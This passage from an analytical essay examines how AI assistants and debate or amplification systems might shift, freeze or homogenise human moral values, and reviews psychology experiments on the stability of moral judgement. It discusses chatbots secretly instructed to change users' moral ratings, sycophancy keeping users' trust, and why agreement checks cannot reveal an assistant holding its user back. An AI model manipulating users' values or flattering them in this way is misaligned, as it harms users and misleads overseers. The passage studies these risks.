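But the model assumes that people hear popular opinions more often than unpopular ones, whereas a debate gives both sides equal time. If only that assumption is changed, liberal support settles where as many liberals switch to the opinion as away from it, at l = 1/(2 − a), where a is the size of the argument advantage in the model. Conservatives, who find both sides equally persuasive, settle at one half. With a = 0.4, liberal support ends at 62.5%, while in the original model it keeps growing. Equal time would therefore raise support for such an opinion while few people hold it and lower it once most people do. This calculation treats every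 argument as a new chance to switch, but experienced judges who have heard both sides many times may stop switching.

Trained debaters could also shift a system's answers without changing any judge's values. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* says that almost everyone values arguments from harm, fairness and liberty, and that hardly anyone values arguments from authority, loyalty or purity more than those. A debater who knows nothing about the judge would therefore do best to argue from harm, fairness or liberty. Positions that people can defend only by appealing to authority, loyalty or purity would then lose more often than their public support would suggest, and the system would learn from those losses. This shift will appeal to people who think widely shared reasons are better reasons, but not to those who think many people have forgotten the importance of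 loyalty.

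## What happens when the AI also influences the people it learns from?

The calculations for amplification and debate assume that people's values change for reasons unrelated to the AI system, which copies the change sooner or later. But overseers and judges spend their working hours reading what AI systems write, and ordinary users talk to assistants every day. If an assistant changes what these people think, the next batch of human judgements will partly reflect the assistant's earlier output. New judgements would then protect less than they seem to, because they would no longer be independent of the old model.

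The case for worrying about this feedback loop rests on arguments, a mathematical model and simulations. Experiments with people have tested only how AI influences human views, not what AI then learns from those views.

### Two ways to corrupt human values

Wei Dai describes two problems that would remain even if an AI system sincerely tried to help its user. Both start from a comparison with machine learning. An image classifier can fail when conditions differ from its training, and it fails badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs found by searching for its mistakes. Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of these weaknesses.

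The first problem is accidental harm. A helpful AI system might give people so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development can't keep up and their judgements become almost random. It might also invent entertainments that people can't resist, because searching for what someone likes most is in effect a search for adversarial examples. Even answering a request could do harm. An Overseer who asks for the strongest argument for reading passengers' emotions at an airport gate could get one that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

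The second problem is that, in a world with many AI systems, people can deliberately use theirs to change other people's values for their own benefit. Wei Dai thinks this is easier to do than to defend against. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values, so an AI system can learn the task by practice. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. People who are certain of their values can tell their assistants to block every message that might change those values, but people who hope to learn from others can't do this without blocking what they might learn from.

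Rohin Shah thinks people are less fragile than the comparison with classifiers suggests. He expects quick moral intuitions to go badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, but says people can also reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from the one humans evolved in, whereas classifiers fail on images almost identical to their training data. Wei Dai replied that intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, especially when people want something to be true, and cited cults and Nazism as cases where other humans had exploited this. Shah agreed on balance that persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist. He sees deliberate manipulation as one of many ways competing AI systems could do damage, and would rather prevent that competition than defend against each kind of attack.

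Christiano accepts that people behave badly on some inputs and that manipulating values is much easier than deliberating well, but he gives the problem lower priority than Wei Dai does. He guessed that work on changes in values was about ten times less cost-effective than work on making AI systems try to help at all, while Wei Dai considered the two risks comparable. Neither estimate came from data. Christiano also thinks that people who care about the problem already have a rough solution, which is to let someone reflect at their own pace, away from the events that put pressure on their values, and take control of their resources later. He thinks the main obstacle is that most people do not care how their values develop. Wei Dai drew the opposite lesson from this indifference, because it leaves AI designers more room to influence the outcome.

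They also disagree about the word "corruption". Christiano avoids it because it suggests a sharp line between good and bad changes, and because listeners assume the speaker wants values to stay fixed. An assistant that kept values fixed would cause a different problem.

### A model of users and assistants

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put that problem into equations. The three work at Google DeepMind. In their model, each user has a personal assistant that learns the user's values and also influences them. The model contains three quantities that change over time:

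- V, the values that the user holds now;
- M, the assistant's estimate of those values;
- E, the values that would serve the user best under present conditions.

E moves because conditions change, for example when a population ages or an economy shifts from farming to industry. In the simulations each quantity has 60 dimensions, but one is enough to see how the model works. V might be how strictly someone guards their privacy, and E might rise because cameras are getting better at recognising strangers.

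The assistant updates its estimate by mixing in the user's current values:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t).

This is the earlier formula for amplification with a mixture of new and old judgement, except that the assistant's learning rate λ replaces p.

The user changes too. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, the rule is

V(t+1) = V(t) + α [M(t) − V(t)] + w [E(t) − V(t)].

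The last term is learning from experience. At w = 0.05, it moves the user 5% of the way to E in each step. The middle term is the assistant's influence, which pulls the user towards M, an average of the user's past values, with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" but add that this name is not standard and that α can be read as a kind of AI influence.

Now let E move at a constant speed v. After a while V and M move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant's estimate moves by λ(V − M) per step, so

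λ (V − M) = v, and therefore V − M = v/λ.

The user moves by w(E − V) − α(V − M) per step. Setting this equal to v and substituting v/λ for V − M gives

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

The assistant's distance from E is the sum of the two:

E − M = (v/w)(1 + α/λ) + v/λ.

With the default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, the user is 0.002/0.05 × 2 = 0.08 behind the best values, compared with 0.04 without AI influence. The assistant is 0.10 behind. The user lives by values that were best 40 steps ago instead of 20. The steps have no fixed length, so they do not translate into months or years.

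| AI influence α | AI learning rate λ | User behind E | AI behind E | Gap between user and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.084 | 0.004 |

The last column, the gap between user and assistant, matters most to anyone who supervises such a system. The gap is v/λ, which does not depend on α. If designers tested the assistant by comparing its estimate with the user's answers, much as Irving and colleagues proposed to compare a reward predictor with a person, they would find a gap of 0.02 whether the user was 0.04, 0.08 or 0.24 behind. Strong influence does not worsen the agreement, because the assistant holds back the user it is measured against.

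Users would have no reason to complain either. In the model, the probability that someone uses the assistant falls with the square of the gap. With a gap of 0.02 and the default sensitivity, it is 99.8%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The assistant keeps its user's trust by agreeing with them, even though both are out of touch with present conditions. Sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, makes the trap harder to escape because it hides part of any remaining gap.

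At the default settings, the harm is small. The model scores from 0 to 1 how well a set of values serves someone, and the score for the user's own values falls from about 0.997 without AI influence to 0.987 with it. At α = 0.5, it falls to 0.89. A faster learning rate helps, as the table's last row shows, because the user's lag depends on the ratio of α to λ. But a fast learner also copies more noise, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could make the system oscillate.

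The lag can also slow down society. In an extension of the model, institutions adapt to what people currently value, so E drifts back towards the average V at a rate κ. The speed at which everything moves is then

v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)].

If κ equals w, norms move at half the outside speed v without AI influence and at a third of v with the default influence. People hold on to old values longer, institutions respond to those people, and conditions then give people less reason to change.

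### Sudden changes

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated shocks, in which E jumps instead of drifting. In one set of runs, E jumped by 0.8, and they counted the steps until the average score returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the AI's influence was stronger. It became much slower when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, which combined strong influence with outdated estimates.

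A smaller experiment used a jump of 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. Users with α = 0.1 were far from E at first but recovered quickly. Users with α = 0.5 stayed far from E until the end and kept using their assistants. The paper describes the second group as trapped and connects this with value lock-in.

"Trapped" is too strong for this model, though. A proof in the paper's appendix shows that every displacement eventually fades for any positive parameter values. Under the model's equations with the default learning rates, the slowest part of a displacement halves in about 14 steps without AI influence, 31 steps with α = 0.1 and 89 steps with α = 0.5. At the end of the 150-step run, the strongly influenced users would still be about 0.55 from the new optimum and the others about 0.09. In a longer run, the strongly influenced users would have recovered too. But if a new shock arrives every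 50 steps, it makes little practical difference that they would eventually have recovered from the first, because the next one arrives before they can.

### What depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that each user has one best set of values at any time, and that experience pushes people towards it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections. If a government began to reward people for informing on their neighbours, E would move towards informing. An assistant that kept its user further behind would then give them some protection, although the equations and the numbers would stay the same.

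We can drop the assumption that E is best and treat it only as the point towards which experience is pushing someone. The assistant then still delays people's response, and the gap between user and assistant is still constant. But the theorem that more AI influence always makes people worse off no longer follows. Nor would the model help anyone decide whether a person who has slowly got used to face recognition should get used to it sooner.

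The theorem also needs the second assumption, that AI influence only ever pulls people towards their own past. Assistants can tell their users things they did not know. Suppose that a share f of the influence pulls the user towards E and the rest towards M. The user's lag becomes

E − V = v [1 + α(1 − f)/λ] / (w + αf).

Setting this equal to v/w, the lag without AI influence, gives f = w/(w + λ), which is one third at the default settings. If more than a third of the assistant's influence points towards present conditions, people lag less with the assistant than without it. If all of it does, the lag falls from 0.04 to about 0.013. The gap between user and assistant is still 0.02, so measuring their agreement could not distinguish an assistant that informs its user from one that holds the user back.

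The AI's influence can be worse in two extensions of the basic model. The first resembles Armstrong's worry that whoever writes the summaries can steer the person who reads them. If half of what users learn about the world comes through the assistant and reflects M instead of E, the lag more than doubles, from 0.08 to 0.18. The second adds fixed values chosen by the developer. If the assistant gives these the same weight as the user's values, then at the default settings users end up halfway between the developer's values and those that would suit them best. They stay there even if the world stops changing, whereas in the basic model the AI's pull disappears once the estimate has caught up. This is closer to Wei Dai's second problem, because someone else has chosen the values that users are pulled toward.

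The figure of 0.08 assumes that conditions keep moving in one direction. In most of the simulations, E instead takes each step in a random direction, so many of the steps cancel out. With the same step length and no other influences, the user's typical distance from E would then be about 0.006 without AI influence and 0.009 with it. AI influence still does some harm in this case, but it no longer doubles the lag.

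Tomašev and colleagues chose the model's parameters themselves and used no measurements of people. They gave every user the same kind of assistant and kept the same users throughout, so the model leaves out cohort replacement. It doesn't include amplification or debate either, but it applies fairly directly to amplification, because an Overseer who takes advice from A[n] and then trains A[n+1] is in the user's position. In the earlier example, the mixed assistant ended up 0.15 behind the weight people put on privacy. With mutual influence, it would still end up 0.15 behind them, but the people would be further behind the view their experience would otherwise have given them. The model fits debate less well, because a debater pulls the judge towards whatever wins. This would pull the judge towards past values only if the debaters had learned what wins from the judge's earlier verdicts.

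### One AI system and many users

Each user in the DeepMind model has a separate assistant. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers a single AI system that learns from and advises everybody. In the paper, "lock-in" means that a belief becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives disappear, so the concern is more about people converging on the same beliefs than about them keeping old ones.

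In their mathematical model, an AI system and its N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes a new, imprecise observation every round. Users report their beliefs, the AI combines them and announces the result, and users update on the announcement as if it were independent evidence. But the announcement already includes what they reported, so they count their own opinions twice. In the next round, the AI learns these overconfident opinions and announces them again.

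Let a be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief and b the weight that each user gives to the AI's. The group becomes certain of a false answer if

(N − 1) × a × b > 1,

and otherwise it finds the truth. Each round adds the same amount of real evidence. Above the threshold, the recycled evidence grows by a constant factor per round and soon outweighs anything people observe, so chance errors from the first few rounds become permanent. With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough. That makes the condition look easy to meet, but Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each member of a large group less. If the AI gave each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition would reduce to b > 1, and users would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

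The model covers questions that have a true answer. When people disagree about how much privacy should count, there may be no true answer for the group to miss, but the group could still settle on whatever most members happened to think when the loop began.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each held an opinion on one of four topics from an online discussion forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy acted as an authority that read all the opinions and announced a combined view. The agents then revised their opinions according to how much they were told to trust the authority. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the agents began in two camps with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds their opinions clustered around 0.9.

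This shows that the loop can erase disagreement among copies of a language model. It is weak evidence about people, who get information from elsewhere and do not follow an instruction to trust an authority. The agents and the authority were also the same model, so a shared bias could explain why the opinions drifted to one end.

The third part of the work uses real conversations from WildChat, the collection that Bhatia and colleagues used as training data in their study. It covers about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. They reasoned that if AI systems learn from users and feed what they learn back to them, variety should fall over time and start to fall faster when a version trained on newer data replaces an older one.

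The results were mixed. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which data existed. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimate for the main measure was also downward but not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Estimates for five other measures were also downward in that group, and two of them were significant.

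Qiu and colleagues treat this as early evidence and say they do not know why variety drops at these dates. Even if the new versions caused the drops, the data cover only what people wrote to a chatbot. Someone who used to ask about religion and now asks mostly for help with tax forms may still hold the same religious views.

### Experiments on people

Experiments in which a chatbot tries to change people's minds give firmer evidence of influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain actions were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. They rated the scenarios again immediately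 afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

The chatbot argued for a more lenient view if someone's first rating was above 5, and for a stricter one if it was below 5.

| Scenarios | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
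| Neutral chatbot | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved by about half a point towards leniency and by more than a point towards strictness, and they had not moved back after two weeks. According to the paper's abstract, the effect grew stronger over those two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not significant in either direction. Judgements about punishment changed less consistently. On the combined measure, they shifted slightly after the conversation and had returned to their original level by the follow-up.

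The design makes the size of the effect hard to judge. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again, because some of them were extreme by chance (regression to the mean). This would also explain why the change lasted, since ratings that were extreme by chance are unlikely to be as extreme in later answers. The stable average in the neutral condition is weak evidence against this explanation, because it mixes high and low ratings whose movements would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for each scenario would have been a simpler way to separate its influence from regression to the mean.

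They also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, because a person can recognise that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it as much as the other one.

Other studies also found that AI systems can change people's beliefs and attitudes. Tomašev and colleagues cite Salvi and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the other person. They also cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. That is the longest follow-up among these studies, but it concerns beliefs about facts. Teng and colleagues mention an experiment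 in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after the researchers had warned them about the bias.

Costello and colleagues' result also complicates Wei Dai's picture, because the AI system changed people's minds for the better. In the DeepMind model's terms, the system pulled them towards E.

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers decided which way the AI system should push, so the results bear mostly on Wei Dai's second problem, in which someone uses AI to change other people's values on purpose. The DeepMind model depends on a subtler effect, in which an assistant that has learned someone's earlier values makes those values slower to change, even though it hasn't been instructed to persuade. The experiments did not measure this effect, so the value of α for real assistants is still a guess.

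## Does reflection make people's moral judgements more stable?

An obvious defence against unsteady or easily influenced judgement is to have people think harder before they answer. Amplification and debate both seem to encourage this, since an Overseer works through a question in parts and a debate judge hears the case for each side. If careful answers change less than quick ones, a system trained on careful answers will inherit less change.

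Thinking harder could affect a person's answers in several ways, though, and one effect does not guarantee another. Suppose the Overseer in the airport example spends an hour thinking about face recognition instead of a minute. She might become more likely to give the same answer next week, which would mean less noise. She might stop being swayed by the wording of the question or by what she was asked just before it. She might reach a different verdict. Her verdict might last for years or change within a month. For example, she could change her mind after an hour's thought and be just as likely to abandon the new position as she was the old one.

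Researchers have also used very different activities to get people to reflect, including a 15-second wait, a set of puzzles, a list of arguments and a philosophy course.

### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, investigated whether people who change a moral judgement reach the new one through reflection. They gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient to provide organs for five others. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), then answered again six to eight days later. Each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed, so neither order nor wording can explain differences between the two sets of answers.

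On average, 49% of ratings changed, by about two points. In 14% of cases the new rating crossed the midpoint, so someone who had been for the killing was now against it, or the reverse. Slightly more than half of the participants reversed at least one judgement. The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66. Sacrificial dilemmas do not seem unusual, since Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability in people's answers to two questionnaires about general moral views.

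Of the original participants, 241 completed a third session a week later, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used to look for signs of reasoning. They checked whether three measures of how reflective people are, including a test of problems whose quick answer is wrong, predicted how often people changed their ratings. None predicted changes overall, but two were weakly related to reversals. People who said they enjoyed thinking reversed their judgements slightly more often, while people who did well on the problems did so slightly less often.

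Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked participants whether they had changed their mind about any dilemma because they had thought about it or discussed it with someone. About 16% said yes. These people accounted for 17% of the rating changes between the first two sessions and 19% of the reversals, which the researchers describe as a small proportion. But both figures are close to the 16% we would expect if these people had changed their ratings as often as everyone else.

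In their remaining test, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong expected reasoned changes to last. They found instead that people who had reversed a judgement once were more likely to reverse it again (odds ratio 4.94), and concluded that the changes generally did not last. This comparison does not settle whether they did, because people who are undecided about a dilemma will reverse more often than others in every interval.

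Kiley and Vaisey's benchmark for the abortion question is more informative. If all reversals are noise, about half of the people who switch should return to their first answer the next time. An odds ratio of 4.94, combined with the average reversal rates (14% in the first interval and 12% in the second), implies that roughly a third of those who had reversed did so again, compared with about 9% of the others. The odds ratio would have to be about 16 for half of them to go back. This calculation is rough because the published odds ratio comes from a model that adjusts for differences between participants and dilemmas, but it suggests that some of the reversals lasted for at least a week. People may have remembered their latest answer and repeated it, so this doesn't show that they had reasons for it either.

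### Is slow judgement steadier judgement?

None of this tests what would happen if people thought for longer. In the kidney experiments, less stable answers tended to take more time, but the delay may not have caused the instability, because close choices both take longer and are easier to reverse. Correlations in the other direction are also hard to interpret. *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* reports that medical students who took longer on a written test of moral reasoning scored higher, but psychology students who took longer did not. It also warns that a long completion time can reflect indecision or difficulty instead of deeper reasoning.

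To separate the effect of thinking from the effect of difficulty, researchers would have to randomly assign people to answer quickly or slowly, then repeat the questions some weeks later. The experiments on reflection described below used random assignment but did not repeat the questions later, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated the questions without varying how long people thought. How reflection affects noise is therefore still mostly guesswork.

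There is a simple standard it would have to meet. If r is the correlation between two sets of answers from the same people, and errors on different occasions are unrelated, the average of k answers has a reliability of

r_k = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

With r = 0.66, averaging two answers raises reliability to about 0.80, and averaging four raises it to 0.89. To do as well as asking twice, reflection would have to halve the variance due to noise. However, people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it, in which case the second answer adds little.

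### Order and wording

The evidence on order and wording is better, but discouraging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar to a sidetrack where it will kill one person. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into its path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person in front of it.

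Schwitzgebel and Cushman told a randomly chosen half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The median time spent on the first case rose from 49 to 98 seconds, so the instructions had some effect.

On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push or Drop. Order also affected whether people treated the two cases as morally equivalent:

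| Pair of cases | Rated the same, Switch first | Rated the same, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced these differences. They also found no sign that the differences were smaller among people who had a doctorate in philosophy, were familiar with the trolley problem, or believed they already had a stable opinion about it. When Switch came second, the share who rated the two cases the same rose from 26% to 56% among professors specialising in ethics, and from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The contrast between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but it gives no reason to think that specialists are immune to the effect of order.

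The strength of this evidence depends on how small a reduction in the order effect the experiment could have detected. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report a 95% chance of detecting an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.23. Given how they coded the variables, this corresponds to a ratio of 1.23⁴, or about 2.3, between the order effect with reflection and the order effect without it. The order effect was an odds ratio of about 2.6. They would almost certainly have noticed if reflection had nearly eliminated the effect, but they could have missed a reduction of a quarter.

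Wording influenced judgements more than order did. In another pair of scenarios, participants chose between saving some people for certain and taking a gamble that might save everybody or nobody. When the options described how many would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When equivalent options described how many would die, 79% did. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Neither reflection nor expertise on this wording effect made a detectable difference.

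One objection is that these responses may be reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, which would make the certain option better under that wording. They answer that the wording should then have the same effect in the second scenario, but answers there were closer to an even split. They still allow that there might be another rational explanation.

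The pattern in the trolley cases suggests that consistency may be part of the problem. Someone who condemns pushing the hiker and then reads Switch may notice that both actions kill one person to save five, and rate them alike. Someone who reads Switch first has no earlier verdict to match. If that is what happens, people are treating like cases alike, as careful thinkers are supposed to, but their conclusion still depends on which case they read first. Methods that adjust principles and judgements until they agree, such as reflective equilibrium, could make the resulting principles depend on that order too.

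The evidence that reflection makes people's moral judgements more stable is mixed. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers saw cases affected which general principles they later accepted, including the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In the later experiment, order did not affect philosophers' acceptance of the doctrine (59% against 62%), but whether they had seen Drop or Push did affect their views on another principle. Among those who had seen Drop, 32% said that harming one person face to face to help several others is morally better than doing so in a less personal way, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

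### Which way reflection moves people

Reflection could change what people say without making their judgements more stable. Much of the research starts from the idea that quick emotional reactions favour rules such as "do not kill", and that reflection leads people to accept a harmful act when it saves more lives. Psychologists call accepting such an act a utilitarian judgement.

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tried to make people reflective by giving them the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of its questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though the answer that first comes to mind is ten. Participants who took the test before reading three dilemmas rated killing one person to save others as more acceptable than participants who took it afterwards did.

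Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, gives the original figures and those from three later attempts, by Paxton and colleagues in 2014 (with a different dilemma), Attie and Knobe in 2017, and Fereday in 2019. In the table, d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The numbers of people, and the values of d for the 2014 and 2017 attempts, are derived from the published test statistics.

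| Experiment | People | Test first | Dilemmas first | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012 | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Paxton and colleagues, 2014 | 17 | 5.5 | 3.0 | about 1.1 |
| Attie and Knobe, 2017 | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 | about 0.13 |
| Fereday, 2019 | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.08 |

The only successful replication was tiny and came from the original team. The two independent attempts found an average effect, weighted by sample size, of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from zero. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two attempts and marks both as failures, though these may overlap with the ones in the table. The method may also be at fault, because Fereday reported that most participants already knew the puzzles, and people who remember the answers don't need to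 reflect.

Experiments that control thinking time directly have not shown clearly which way reflection moves moral judgements. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people who answered dilemmas under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time, and 559 who answered after a delay did so 45.3% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. In an experiment in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, about 65 people answered quickly and then had a second chance to answer with no time limit. Utilitarian choices rose from 48% to 54% in dilemmas where the harm was a side effect and involved no physical force, but did not change reliably in the others. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, says that researchers have made the link between reflection and utilitarian judgement look more consistent than it is by citing studies selectively.

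Asking people for reasons may even push them the other way. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to whether an act broke a moral rule. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) notes in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that they did not become more sensitive to the act's consequences. The trolley experiment had a similar result. Reflective participants rated Drop as worse by about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly two thirds of a point on the seven-point scale, and Push as slightly worse. They were also less likely to rate the two cases in a pair the same (39% against 54%).

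The people whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman made to reflect shifted their position by about as much as changing the order of the cases did, and order still affected them. What people do while they reflect also seems to matter. Solving puzzles, waiting and listing one's reasons are not interchangeable, so a designer who asks for "considered" answers has to choose one of them.

### Arguments, and whether they change minds

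Amplification and debate give people more than time to think. An assistant can list considerations that a person had missed, and a debater can attack a weak reason. *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* also included an experiment in which participants read about consensual incest between adult siblings, with either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strength of the argument affected participants' judgements more when they had time to think about it. This is encouraging, because it suggests that time helps people tell good arguments from bad ones.

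But a Czech team could not reproduce the result with much larger samples. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), whose title repeats the original's, reports two replications with 347 and 717 students, who had either two minutes to consider the argument or no time. In the first replication, neither the argument's strength nor the extra time made a difference. In the second, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for students with time to think. The team concluded that the benefit of extra time either does not exist or depends on circumstances that nobody has identified.

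In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants first chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both. Opposing reasons changed more decisions than supporting reasons did, but the effect was consistently small. Most people kept their first decision whichever reasons they read, and that decision predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. Participants also rated reasons for their own side more favourably. Ebrahim Ahmadi found the same pattern in a study published in Persian.

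Judges in debates about facts changed their minds more readily. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, most judges who started out wrong but not very confident switched to the right answer. This may be because people find it easier to accept a correction about cloth masks than about whether to kill a patient for his organs. It may also be because two debaters answering a judge's questions are more persuasive than a list of reasons. No experiment has compared factual and moral questions using the same procedure.

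Longer instruction may change people's judgements more than a few minutes with a list does. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) report in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* that teaching people philosophy changed their views on issues such as abortion and eating meat. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also cite work by Horne and colleagues, who found that people sometimes give up a judgement when they realise it conflicts with a general principle they hold. This resembles the reasoned revision in the airport example, where the Overseer compared face recognition with a guard checking her passport photo.

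How long a change in moral judgement lasts is weak evidence about how it came about. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot with secret instructions to shift people's moral ratings produced changes that were still there after two weeks. A well-reasoned change can also be short-lived if the person meets a better argument the following week. Designers therefore can't reliably pick out reasoned changes by waiting a few months and keeping what is left.

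### Giving reasons for an opinion one did not state

Designers might instead ask people to explain their answers, as Keswani and colleagues recommend for the kidney choices. Designers would then count a change as reasoned revision if the person gave a good explanation for it, and as drift or noise otherwise. This assumes that the explanation at least partly reflects how the person reached the answer.

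Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test this. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when participants turned the page. When they turned back, they found their original ratings next to statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism now appeared to have strongly agreed that this should be permitted.

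The researchers asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two that the trick had reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the researchers first summed up the position aloud ("so you do agree that …?"). Even so, participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

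People had views on at least some of these matters. The undetected reversals moved the apparent opinion by an average of 4.4 points. People noticed reversals more often when they had given a more extreme rating, but they still missed almost a third of those at the very ends of the scale. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions did no better than the rest. Politically active participants were more likely to catch a reversal at once if the statement concerned a current issue than if it stated a general principle.

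Some participants may have suspected something and said nothing. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy, for instance by telling people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. Afterwards they explained the trick and counted anyone who then claimed to have felt that something was wrong as having noticed, which would tend to overstate the number who really had. The experiment can't show how often people invent reasons in ordinary life, where nobody has tampered with the form. But it does show that people can fluently defend a view minutes after stating the opposite, so an explanation alone is poor evidence that someone changed their mind through reasoning.

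The result also bears on assistants that remind people of their earlier views. The Choice Blindness Lab at Lund University reports that people's later preferences change to fit false information about what they chose before. Suppose an assistant has stored the wrong answer about location sharing and tells its user, "You said last year that you were comfortable with this." She may accept the record, find reasons for it and become comfortable with sharing her location. If the designers then ask her again, her answer will match the mistaken record.

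### What a system would copy from more reflective people

Suppose the designers of an amplification system can pay for two minutes of each person's time per question. They could ask for one slow answer, or for two quick answers in separate sessions, with the considerations in a different order each time. The evidence favours the second plan. Two answers reduce noise by a predictable amount if the errors are independent, and changing the order reveals any effect it has. For Switch, the designers would see average ratings of 3.2 and 4.2 and know that the answer depends on the procedure. The average of 3.7 would be no more correct than either rating, but a system trained on a single order would learn 3.2 or 4.2 as if it were what people think.

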